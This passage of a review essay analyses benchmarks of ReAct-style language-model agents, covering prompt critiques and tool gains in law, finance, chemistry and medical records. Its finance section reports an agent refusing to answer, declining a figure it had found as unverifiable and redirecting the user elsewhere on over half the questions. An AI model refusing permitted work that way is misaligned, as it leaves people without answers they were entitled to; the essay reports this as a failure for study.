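*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) extended this to other models and replaced the weak Wikipedia tool with Google search. Two of its researchers had worked on the original paper, so it isn't an independent replication. With prompting alone, GPT-4 scored lower on HotpotQA with ReAct (42.0%) than with chain of thought (45.0%), while GPT-3.5 scored higher with ReAct (31.4%, compared with 28.0%). Fine-tuning on 500 successful GPT-4 trajectories raised GPT-3.5's ReAct score to 39.2%. The fine-tuned agent also coped better with failed searches. When half of all searches returned nothing, its score fell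 from 39.2% to 33.6%, while the prompted agent's fell from 31.4% to 20.8%.

Current agents use models trained to use tools, so they are more like the fine-tuned PaLM models than the prompted ones. ReAct's lower score than chain of thought in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, although models without an agent framework have improved as well.

### The critique of the thoughts and examples

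*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) examines which part of the prompt was responsible for the ALFWorld result. Its experiments kept the original code and changed only the examples, in three ways.

The first change gathered all the thoughts in an example into one block at the start, before any action, and removed details that the agent couldn't yet know. If the benefit came from alternating between thought and action, this should have lowered scores, but in the tests it raised GPT-4's score from 23.3% to 43.3%.

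A placebo version of the prompt replaced the useful thoughts with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". Another version added failed actions and the game's reply, "Nothing happens", to the examples, which raised GPT-4's score to 50%.

Finally, Verma and colleagues made the examples less like the task. Yao and colleagues had always shown the agent two examples of the same type as the task it was about to attempt, such as two heating tasks before a heating task. Verma and colleagues replaced one or both with examples of another type, or replaced 36 object and place names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet".

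The same three researchers published a revised version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), with an acting-only baseline and a later version of GPT-4. Its main ALFWorld results, as percentages of games completed, are these:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acting only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
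| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example of another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Every model's performance collapsed when both examples came from another task type. GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object but the task required putting away two. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the similarity between example and task explains ReAct's performance, and that the models were retrieving a pattern from the prompt rather than reasoning.

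There is strong evidence that these agents needed closely matched examples. This need is a serious limitation for professional work, where nobody can write two examples of every task in advance. Similarity explains why either agent worked at all, but similarity alone can't explain the gap that Yao and colleagues reported between ReAct and acting only, because both agents had the same examples apart from the thoughts. For similarity to explain the gap, thoughts would have to help only when the examples match. This could be tested by giving the acting-only agent mismatched examples too and comparing its drop in performance with ReAct's.

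The first four rows of the table give better evidence against the value of the thoughts, but it is mixed. GPT-4 did far better without thoughts. Claude 3 Opus did better with them, and its score fell 26.6 points when a placebo replaced their content. The scores of the two GPT-3.5 models changed by about 7 points in opposite directions, which is within the range of chance. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games each. The paper's 95% intervals run to about 10 points either side, as expected for 100 games, but for 60 games they should be about 12 or 13.

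Output format may explain part of GPT-4's low score with ReAct. GPT-4o scored zero in every ALFWorld condition because it wrote justifications where the game expected only a command, and Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser. That choice is defensible for comparing prompts, but some scores may reflect how well a model follows a 2022 text format more than how well it plans. Their WebShop results don't resolve this, because every condition scored 8% or less, compared with the 40% that Yao and colleagues had reported for ReAct, and they couldn't obtain the original set of instructions.

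### Later tests, and agents without worked examples

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, repeated the comparison on all 134 ALFWorld games and got the opposite result. ReAct beat an agent without thoughts on each of four models:

| Model | Without thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 |

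GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B had both scored zero in the critique's version of the game, so the set-up evidently matters a lot. Results may differ because some prompts give more help than others. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that listing the valid commands changes success on ALFWorld and a similar game by about 10–20%.

Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement for ReAct in which the model's thought assesses its current state in relation to the goal instead of planning the next action. This raised GPT-4o's score to 93.3% and doubled Llama 3.1 8B's to 60.5%. The smaller model's gain is hard to reconcile with the view that the content of the thoughts barely matters.

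They also measured how thoughts work. With Llama 3.1 8B, they calculated the entropy of the next action,

$$H_t = -\sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid c_t)\,\log \pi(a \mid c_t),$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it favours one. The average was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. A thought makes the model commit to an action, and if the thought is wrong, it commits to a wrong action. In one game, the agent had picked up a bottle of soap from a cabinet and put it back, and its next thought sent it back to the same cabinet to look for a bar of soap.

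Kim and colleagues still put a worked example in the prompt, but many current agents don't use one. The ReAct prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) gives only general instructions to think, choose one action and observe the result, and is the same for software repair and for GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The critique's main finding doesn't apply directly to such an agent, because its prompt has no example for the task to resemble. A related worry is that developers may have trained the model on trajectories that resemble the test, which the 2024 experiments don't measure.

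Recent results on whether written thoughts help these agents vary with the task. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested an agent system on puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule. Removing the system's scratchpad for thoughts lowered its score from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop too large to explain by chance, and cut the cost by 32%. A single model call with chain of thought scored 30.00%. The system therefore kept most of its advantage over a single call without the scratchpad, and that advantage came from dividing up the work and checking solutions by running them.

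In customer service tasks, forced thinking hurt agents more often than it helped. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared tool-calling agents that had to write a private thought before every step with agents that had no thinking tool. Across five models and three settings, forced thinking raised the success rate in 5 of 15 cases and lowered it in 10. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 73.3% to 65.5% on retail tasks but rose from 44% to 52% on airline tasks, while GPT-5's fell on both.

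Li and colleagues attribute part of the harm to poor communication. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a single item, but the shop could only cancel whole orders. The agent without thoughts explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with thoughts reasoned about the request privately, never mentioned the restriction, and got the customer's approval to cancel.

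Thinking can also interfere with tool use. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model did a calculation in its thoughts, confidently but wrongly, and never called the code tool that it used correctly when thinking was off. In other cases, the model's prior belief distorted the search query, or the model concluded that an online document was inaccessible and didn't search for it.

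## Gains from information and specialised tools in law, finance and chemistry

The Wikipedia tool in the 2022 experiments was deliberately weak, and ReAct gained little from it. Professional agents have much better tools, such as databases of court decisions and company accounts, and programs that predict how chemicals react. The gains with such tools can be very large, in one case 71 percentage points. But the experiments behind these figures are better evidence about tools than about ReAct, because they either change the information, the tools and the loop together, or give both systems a loop and change only the tools.

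### Legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with and without tools on 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions, each with a reference answer, a list of sources and a rubric of about nine yes-or-no criteria. In one question, a haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company, the compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops honouring its warranty. The models must say whether the haulage company can stop its lease payments and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

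The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions, open pages, and store long documents to query later. For comparison, the same models answered in a single call without tools. GPT-5.4 graded every answer. On a sample of criteria, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time.

An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion and its citations were correct. Drozdov and colleagues also reported partial credit, the share of the rubric's points that an answer earned, with more important criteria worth more points.

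| Model | Fully correct, single call (%) | Fully correct, agent (%) | Partial credit, single call (%) | Partial credit, agent (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.7 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 57.9 | 83.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 31.2 | 50.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5 | 20.8 | 60.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.2 | 12.6 | 42.6 | 68.0 |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.7 | 27.2 | 53.2 | 78.8 |

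All 13 models scored higher as agents than in a single call, by 22.5 points on average, and the lowest-scoring agent beat the highest-scoring single call. The models date from February to June 2026, so newer ones may well score higher in both conditions.

The citation requirement puts the single call at a disadvantage. The rubrics specify authorities that a correct answer must cite, and one invalid web address makes the whole answer count as wrong. An agent can copy the address of a page it has just opened, whereas a bare model has to reproduce it from memory. Even so, in 4.3% of agent runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the citation check. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 met every criterion after 174 tool calls but cited nothing. Drozdov and colleagues don't give the equivalent figure for single calls, which would show how much of the 22.5 points comes from the check.

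Partial credit is a fairer measure because a bad address doesn't cancel the points for the rest of the answer. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score still fell from 85.4% to 63.0%, and the average fall was 25.6 points, so the citation check can't explain the whole gap. But some of the lost points were for naming authorities, and the totals don't separate these from the points for reaching the right legal conclusion. A law firm should count the citations because it needs them. A test of whether an agent reasons better about the law would have to score the two separately and add a full-context call with the relevant authorities in the prompt. The benchmark has no such condition and no fixed pipeline, so it can't show that finding the sources required a loop.

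The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 1.4 times as much partial credit with tools as without, but gave about five times as many fully correct answers. Much of this difference comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer met each of $k$ criteria independently with probability $p$, it would be fully correct with probability $p^k$. For the average rubric of 9.4 criteria, that is 23% when $p$ is 0.854 and only 1% when $p$ is 0.63. The real rates are higher, probably because an answer that includes the governing rule tends to meet several criteria at once, but all-or-nothing scoring still widens the gap.

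Drozdov and colleagues point out that the strongest models lost the most without tools, and conclude that their advantage comes from finding and reading the law, not from remembering it. The fully correct scores support this only weakly, because every single-call score was between 2.2% and 8.7%, so a model with a high agent score had more points to lose. The partial-credit scores are more convincing. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for second place among the single calls but came tenth among the agents, while GLM-5.2 gained 32 points from tools and overtook it. Knowing the law and being able to research it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

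### More searching and better answers

Across the 13 models, more turns and tool calls did not predict higher accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns, 11.7 per question, and scored highest. Kimi K2.6 averaged nearly 100 turns and 112 tool calls but was fully correct 15.5% of the time. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have done better with more searches.

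*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, found a different pattern when it ran 22 models in a ReAct-based harness on 537 questions about company filings. It had no tool-free condition, so its scores don't measure uplift, but it did analyse the agents' tool use. The best models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explored more than most. Llama 4 Maverick made only 1.7 tool calls per question and often tried to extract information from documents it had never retrieved. GPT-4o mini was the exception because it made 24.8 calls per question but had an accuracy of only 10.8%. It often repeated a search that had just returned an error.

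The two findings are compatible. An agent needs enough calls to reach its sources, and the weak models of 2025 often made too few. Once an agent has made enough calls, a long run may just mean that it is stuck.

After retrieving the sources, an agent still has to do the harder legal work of reconciling them. In *Legal Research Bench*, agents were fully correct on 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, some of them conflicting, and on 29.9% of the others. All 13 models had this gap, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for rubric length and the number of sources.

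### A financial database and web search

In finance, *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) measured what a structured database adds to web search. The answer to each of its 500 questions is a single number, such as the 472 million dollars in amortisation of intangible assets that the medical company Stryker reported for 2020. Every agent could search the web. In some configurations, the agent also had three tools for a financial database: one to find a company's identifier, one to list the figures available for it, and one to fetch the values for a given period.

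| Model, with reasoning on | Web search only (%) | Web search and database (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8 | 90.8 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2 | 90.6 | 21.4 |

In both columns, each model ran as an agent in its own company's software, where it could search, read the results and search again. The gains therefore measure the effect of the database tools, not the agent loop, and neither column can be compared with a bare model because none was tested.

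Kim and Huang disclose that they work for Daloopa, the company that supplies both the database and the correct answers. They drew the questions from database entries that a person had verified, so the database always contained the answer, under Daloopa's own definition of the figure. The results are therefore close to a best case for the product. An analyst would also ask questions that the database doesn't cover, and the gain on those would be smaller.

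Claude with web search scored very low because on 55% of the questions it found relevant information but "gave up", either searching until the 120-second limit or declining to answer. In one case, a search result contained the quarterly revenue it needed, $45.2 billion, but Claude replied that it couldn't verify the figure from primary sources and recommended the company's investor relations page. GPT-5.2 gave up on 8% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on fewer than 1%.

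The search tools also differed. According to the paper's main text, Claude's tool returned only short extracts, while the other two could open full pages and read tables in PDF filings. According to an appendix, however, all three were restricted to extracts. Kim and Huang attribute 35 of the 71 points to giving up and 36 to the search tool, but no run changed one without the other, so the split is only a rough estimate.

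The split changes if we assume that Claude would have been equally accurate on the questions it abandoned. It answered 19.8% of all the questions correctly and gave up on 55%, so it was right on about 44% of the rest. At that accuracy it would have scored 44% overall, and giving up would account for about 24 points. The scoring also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although many analysts would prefer a refusal to a wrong number. For a firm whose agents can already search the web competently, the gains of 18 and 21 points are a better guide to the value of a database than the gain of 71.

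The published figures also allow a rough estimate of what repeated searching added for Claude once it had the database. The shortest route to an answer takes three calls in a set order: find the company, find the right series of figures, and fetch the value. Claude's first search for the series succeeded on 87.2% of questions, and it answered 92.9% of those correctly. When the first search failed, it kept searching and was right 76.6% of the time. The two groups contribute

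$$0.872 \times 92.9 + 0.128 \times 76.6 \approx 81.0 + 9.8 = 90.8.$$

A fixed pipeline that made each of the three calls once, with the model choosing the search terms, might therefore have scored about 81%. In that case, letting the model retry would improve the score by up to 10 points. This is an estimate, because nobody ran that pipeline.

Most of the remaining errors came from how the database labels financial years. Of Claude's 46 errors with reasoning and the database, 29 involved the wrong period. Daloopa labels a financial year by the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". The agents followed the more common convention and requested "2023FY". The tool descriptions didn't include this detail, and adding a sentence about it might have prevented many of these errors without changing the model or the loop.

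### Specialised tasks and exam questions in chemistry

Tools greatly improved performance on some questions and reduced it on others in an early chemistry study. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a ReAct agent with 29 tools, including web search, a Python interpreter, converters between chemical notations, and neural networks that predict reactions and molecular properties. They compared the agent with the same models answering in one call with a chain of thought.

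Some of the tests were specialised tasks on molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. The others were exam questions at school, college and graduate level.

| Task | GPT-4o alone (%) | GPT-4o agent (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convert a structure to its systematic name | 0.0 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
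| Predict the product of a reaction | 12.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 80.0 |
| Propose starting materials for a product | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate exam questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

On the specialised tasks, the agents were about as good as their tools. The best specialised programs without a language model scored 78% on predicting products and 42% on proposing starting materials, the same as the GPT-4o agent. The two agents had nearly the same scores, although Claude was somewhat better than GPT-4o when neither had tools. The language model had to pick the right program and pass the molecule to it. A fixed pipeline that sent every reaction question to the same program would probably have done as well.

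A chemistry expert and two doctoral students then classified the GPT-4o agent's errors. On the specialised tasks, over 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from neural networks that predicted the wrong result. On the school and college questions, over 90% of the 64 errors were reasoning errors, usually a mistake partway through a sensible approach.

One question asked what remains after one gram of rubidium reacts with one gram of bromine. The agent used Python to calculate the quantities correctly, as 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then noted that the rubidium would need only 0.00585 moles of bromine, less than the amount available, but wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first.

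Some errors came from using tools that the agent didn't need. When asked which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity, the agent first recalled the general trend in the periodic table, but then searched the web. It accepted the answer in the search service's summary, silicon, although the correct answer was calcium.

Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question. They didn't test this directly, but one result fits it. With five worked examples in the prompt, the Claude agent's score on the school and college questions rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% that Claude scored alone with examples. The GPT-4o agent also improved, to 75.7%, but stayed below GPT-4o alone. The tools were the same in each case, so at least part of the loss came from how the agent used them. Claude's gain on the calculation questions,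 where it often ran Python, also shows that tools can help with exams when the difficulty is arithmetic.

The exam results come from small samples. With only 70 school and college questions, the GPT-4o agent's loss of 9.5 points amounts to about seven questions. Yu and colleagues also removed questions that every model answered correctly in early trials, which makes any difference look larger as a percentage. But both models lost points on both the school and college set and the graduate set, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

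### Chemistry agents in 2026

Newer models also show large gains on specialised work. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models as ReAct-style agents on 1,078 tasks from chemical research, such as designing molecules, planning syntheses and calculating energies. The agents had 75 specialised tools and general ones for running Python and handling files. The researchers then repeated the tasks with all tool calls disabled.

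Every model did much worse without tools. GLM-5.3, the best agent, fell from 54.5% of the available credit to 23.9%, and the average fell from about 44% to 19%. Models that did better as agents generally gained more from the tools. The test didn't include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main GPT models, so it doesn't show how well the strongest systems would do.

Some of these tasks are impossible without tools, because the grader checks files the agent created or experiments it ran in a simulated laboratory. But only 70 of the 1,078 tasks are of this kind, and they contribute less than 3 points of GLM-5.3's 31-point gain, so most of the gain comes from tasks that a model without tools could at least attempt.

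The remaining failures often occurred after the software had run properly. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to calculate the energy difference between two conformers, which are shapes a molecule can take when its bonds rotate. Four of its eight planned calculations exceeded the computing budget. The agent noted that the other results weren't enough for the method, but substituted a scaled correction from the other conformer and submitted a value twice the reference. In another task, GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison the catalyst, dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%, when the measured yield was 0.5%.

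*Crucible* covers work that chemists do with software, so it doesn't show whether current agents still lose points on exam questions. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* (2025) is relevant to the contrast between these two kinds of task. It introduced Corral, a test framework with four environments in chemistry and materials science, and compared the text-based ReAct format with structured tool calls. The choice of format mattered surprisingly little. Success depended much more on how well the available tools fitted the task. Neither format made up for a poor fit, and when the model already had the necessary knowledge, the framework could add work without any benefit.

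Corral measured fit by the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This similarity can show that a tool for predicting reactions is relevant to a question about reactions, but not whether its predictions are accurate. If a good fit is essential, someone who knows the field has to choose and build the tools, but part of the appeal of a general-purpose agent was that developers wouldn't need that expertise.

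Ríos-García and colleagues extended Corral to eight scientific domains and more than 25,000 runs. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the environment and the scope of the task for 30.1%, and the choice between the two scaffolds for 1.5%. Both scaffolds ran a loop with the same tools, so the 1.5% doesn't measure how much a language model gains from having a loop or tools.

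Agents can still make many errors even when their tools suit the task well. In *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), ReAct agents estimated the cost of the chemicals for a reaction. They had tools for every step: identifying compounds, retrieving supplier quotes, finding molecular weights and doing arithmetic. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, came within 25% of the correct cost in 50.6% of its estimates, compared with 66.9% for people. ChemDFM and ChemLLM, two models with extra training in chemistry, identified about half of the compounds but hardly used the tools, and none of their estimates fell within that range.

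Failed runs usually contained more tool calls than successful ones, 52% more for Qwen3.5-Plus and 38% more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the extra calls were repeated requests for supplier quotes. GPT-5, however, made 14% fewer calls in its failed runs, which suggests it sometimes stopped before it had enough information.

An obvious comparison for the agent would be a fixed pipeline that uses the model only to read the reaction and a program to calculate the cost, but the experiments didn't include one. Once the compounds and quantities are known, the program can find the correct cost by choosing the smallest pack that covers the required mass of each chemical, adding up the prices and dividing by the grams of product. The benchmark's own reference answers come from a program that does this.

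### Knowing when to use a tool

A simple equation connects the gains with the losses. Suppose that an agent calls a tool on a share $q$ of the questions and answers the others exactly as the bare model would. If the bare model's accuracy on the questions in that share is $b$ and the agent's is $a$, the uplift is

$$U = q\,(a - b).$$

When GPT-4o had to name molecules, $b$ was zero, $a$ was about 0.7, and the agent could call a converter for almost every question, so the uplift was 70 points. On the exam questions, $b$ was already high, and an unnecessary search or a mistake in handling the result could push $a$ below $b$, making the uplift negative. The equation is only an approximation because it ignores any effect of the tool descriptions on questions where the agent never calls a tool.

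It also shows why an accurate tool can be nearly useless if $q$ is small. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LRAS*, gave a model a search tool for 705 Chinese legal exam questions it had answered wrongly. The model searched on only 202 of them (28.7%) and corrected 58. Since $b = 0$ by selection and $a$ was also about 0.287, the gain on this set was 8.2 points.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the model's failure to recognise what it doesn't know. That is part of the problem, but most of the questions on which the model did search stayed wrong. If the success rate had been the same for the other 503 questions, searching every time would have corrected about 200 of the 705. Even the 58 corrections may slightly overstate the tool's benefit. The test included only questions that the model had got wrong, so it couldn't reveal any correct answers that a search would have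 spoiled, and a second attempt without searching might have corrected a few anyway.

How much searching helps also depends on how hard the question is. On easier legal questions, Zhou and colleagues found that search raised accuracy only from 83.8% to 88.2%. On harder ones, the model scored about 35% alone, 39.0% with a fixed retrieval step and 49.2% when it could decide what to search for and keep searching. The difference between the last two scores is a promising sign for the loop, but the fixed step drew on a knowledge database while the agent searched the web, so the source of the information may also have changed.

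Training can raise both $q$ and $a$. Zhou and colleagues first trained models on examples of when to search, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on questions that were still hard for the models. The models searched more than once on fewer than 3% of questions after the first stage, while the smallest model did so on 49.7% after the second. The average score of Qwen3-14B on four sets of legal tests rose from 58.9% to 67.5%. Some of that gain may come from practice on Chinese legal questions rather than from searching.

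In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training more cleanly. They kept the questions, the chemistry tools and the loop the same and trained only the model, on about 1,600 questions with known sequences of correct tool calls. Training raised the share of correct answers from 54.0% to 68.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 24.5% to 64.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the Llama model made most of the calls it needed, but only 37% of its calls were needed. A vendor that compared its trained agent with an untrained bare model would credit training gains like these to the framework.

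When Dariani and colleagues rewarded a model for making all the right tool calls but didn't penalise extra ones, it learned to make about 18 calls per question when three were enough. In 97% of runs, it used up its budget without giving an answer.

An agent also has to use what a tool returns. In one *Crucible* task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a compound, and a tool showed that the model's preferred structure had the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked that structure first and put a candidate with the right formula second. Seven of the molecular design tasks had constraints that no molecule could satisfy. Across the 14 models, agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that a constraint was impossible to meet.

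Ríos-García and colleagues found that such lapses were common. In 68% of the trajectories they examined, the agent ignored at least one result, though the share of all results ignored may be lower. Not every lapse is harmful. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine work such as setting up simulations, where the agents were most successful, and lower, at 60%, in tasks such as identifying an unknown substance. An agent can often complete routine tasks by following the standard procedure, but identifying a substance depends on using each result to narrow down the possibilities.

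The researchers also tried giving agents the opening steps of a successful run. On routine tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. For identifying substances and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, including almost all of its tool calls and results.

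## What the loop adds when both sides have the same information

The gains in law, finance and chemistry came largely from sources and programs that the other side of each comparison lacked. A test of the loop itself has to give both sides the same information. *Synthetic Hospital* does this with the records of fictional patients. It has 1,268 patients and 5,602 visits, based on medical exam questions, and the correct diagnoses were fixed before a language model turned each case into a continuous record. When ten physicians tried to tell five of these records from five real ones, they were right 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

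### Three conditions on the same patient records

The experiment ran GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout on 100 of the patients under three conditions:

- In the full-context single call, the model received the relevant parts of the record in its prompt and answered once.
- The full-context agent received the same material but worked in a loop, with 13 tools for consulting the record system and a budget of 40 actions.
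- The self-retrieving agent had the same tools and budget but started with only a patient identifier.

Two differences between the scores $S$ then separate two effects:

$$\text{loop effect} = S_{\text{full-context agent}} - S_{\text{single call}},$$

$$\text{self-retrieval effect} = S_{\text{self-retrieving agent}} - S_{\text{full-context agent}}.$$

The loop effect is the change in performance when the model gets the same information but works in a loop instead of answering in a single call. The self-retrieval effect is the further change when the model, still in the loop, gathers the information itself instead of being given it. The two effects add up to the ordinary agent's uplift over a full-context call. A test without the middle condition, the loop with full context supplied, would measure only this total, so a loss from the loop could hide a gain from choosing what to read.

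For the diagnosis task, the models had to list a patient's conditions across all visits. The other tasks were to summarise the record, to rank the sections that bore on the diagnoses, and to work out what a doctor wanted to learn from a tersely worded scan order. The ranking score is the share of relevant sections in the top five. The other tasks use versions of the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

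where $P$ is the share of the model's items that are correct and $R$ is the share of the correct items that the model found. For diagnosis, $R$ gives more weight to serious conditions.

| Task | Model | Full-context single call | Full-context agent | Self-retrieving agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis | GPT 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.669 | 0.628 | 0.810 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.894 |
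| Summary | GPT 5.3 | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.255 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Ranking evidence | GPT 5.3 | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.820 | 0.654 | 0.796 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.737 | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Scan orders | GPT 5.3 | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.438 | 0.422 | 0.417 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.400 | 0.164 | 0.202 |

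On tasks other than diagnosis, the loop lowered the score in all nine combinations of task and model. The loss was tiny for the two stronger models on scan orders, and between 0.07 and 0.19 on summaries and evidence. Agents that had to find the record themselves mostly did about as well as agents that were given it, so finding the information was not the main difficulty.

Diagnosis was the exception, with the self-retrieving agent beating the single call for all three models, by 0.14, 0.14 and 0.34. But for GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large, the loop effect was still slightly negative, and the whole gain came from letting the agent choose what to read. The researchers' explanation is that the evidence for a diagnosis is scattered across visits, so selective reading works better than one very long prompt.

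The gain may come from copying earlier diagnoses. In these records, the history section of each later note begins with a list of the diagnoses from earlier visits, so an agent that opens the latest note could find much of the answer there. Llama 4 Scout came ninth of ten models at diagnosis in the benchmark's main single-call test, yet as a self-retrieving agent it beat GPT 5.3 and matched the best of seven physicians who had tried a smaller set of cases. It seems more likely that the model found the list than that opening files made it an expert at diagnosis. Finding the list is useful in a real hospital too, but a test with the lists removed would show how much diagnosing the agents did.

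The loop effect also includes failures to answer, because a session without a readable answer scored zero. Failed sessions used 145,000 input tokens on average, compared with 60,000 for successful ones. The researchers suggest that long runs overwhelm smaller models. That is plausible, but failing to settle on an answer could also cause the long runs, since the agent keeps going until its budget runs out.

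Prompts probably mattered as much as the loop on at least one task, summarisation. In the benchmark's main test, GPT 5.3 scored 0.489 on summaries in a single call, with a prompt that listed standardised medical concepts from the record. It scored 0.342 in this comparison, and the 0.147 difference is about as large as the loss from the loop.

The experiment used only one scaffold, so a better one might lose less. When a developer can predict which parts of the record a task needs, the researchers recommend considering a scripted retrieval step followed by a single call.

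### Agents and a fixed pipeline on patient databases

A whole hospital database won't fit in a prompt, so for questions about thousands of patients the natural comparison is a fixed pipeline with access to the same data. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues made this comparison at the drug company Bayer in *ASCENT* (2026). They prepared 156 questions about a US health record database in its original format and 153 parallel questions for OMOP, a standard format for clinical data.

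Each question contains a trap. One asks for the one-year incidence of gout, which means new cases only. A query that counts everyone with a gout diagnosis that year runs without error and returns a believable number, but it includes people who already had gout. A system passes if its logic avoids the trap.

The pipeline writes a database query, looks up the medical codes, runs the query and reports the result, without revising anything. The agents could also inspect the tables, run trial queries and change their approach. The pipeline's pass rate was 50% in the original format and 49% in OMOP. Across ten configurations using Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents scored 26.7 points higher on the original format (95% interval 18.7 to 35.0) and 20.4 points higher on OMOP (13.3 to 27.5).

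The loop produced no detectable gain with gpt-oss-120b, an older open model. The average change was −3.0 points on the original format (−11.2 to 5.3) and +4.6 on OMOP (−2.0 to 11.3). The model barely used the loop, making between 3.5 and 4.8 tool calls per question, compared with the pipeline's three.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because other models wrote the pipeline's queries. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them for OMOP, and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote them for the original format. The agents, which ran on Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek, could call the same query writers, so a second model directed the one writing the queries. Some of the gain may therefore come from the second model's knowledge of epidemiology, and some from the extra tools.

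Ziletti and colleagues also tested Sonnet 5 without the query writers, so it had to write its own queries. With a plain prompt, it scored 76% and 84% on the two formats, compared with 75% on both when it had the query writers, so it didn't need the other models to reach that score. The most useful missing test is Sonnet 5 writing one query in one attempt. If it scored 50% that way, most of the gain would come from the loop, but if it scored 70%, most would come from using a model that can detect the traps.

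Without the query writers, the agent made 17 to 19 calls per question but still finished sooner than the pipeline, apparently because its steps were quicker. The agent took 197 seconds on the original format and 177 on OMOP, while the pipeline took 231 and 180.

The traps probably make the gain larger than it would be in everyday use. Ziletti and colleagues note that existing systems already answer routine descriptive questions with over 95% accuracy, which leaves little for a loop to correct. The grading might also have favored an agent that discussed its choices at length over a pipeline that didn't, because two language models judged each answer from its query and reasoning, and a third settled disagreements.

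### OpenManus and its own model

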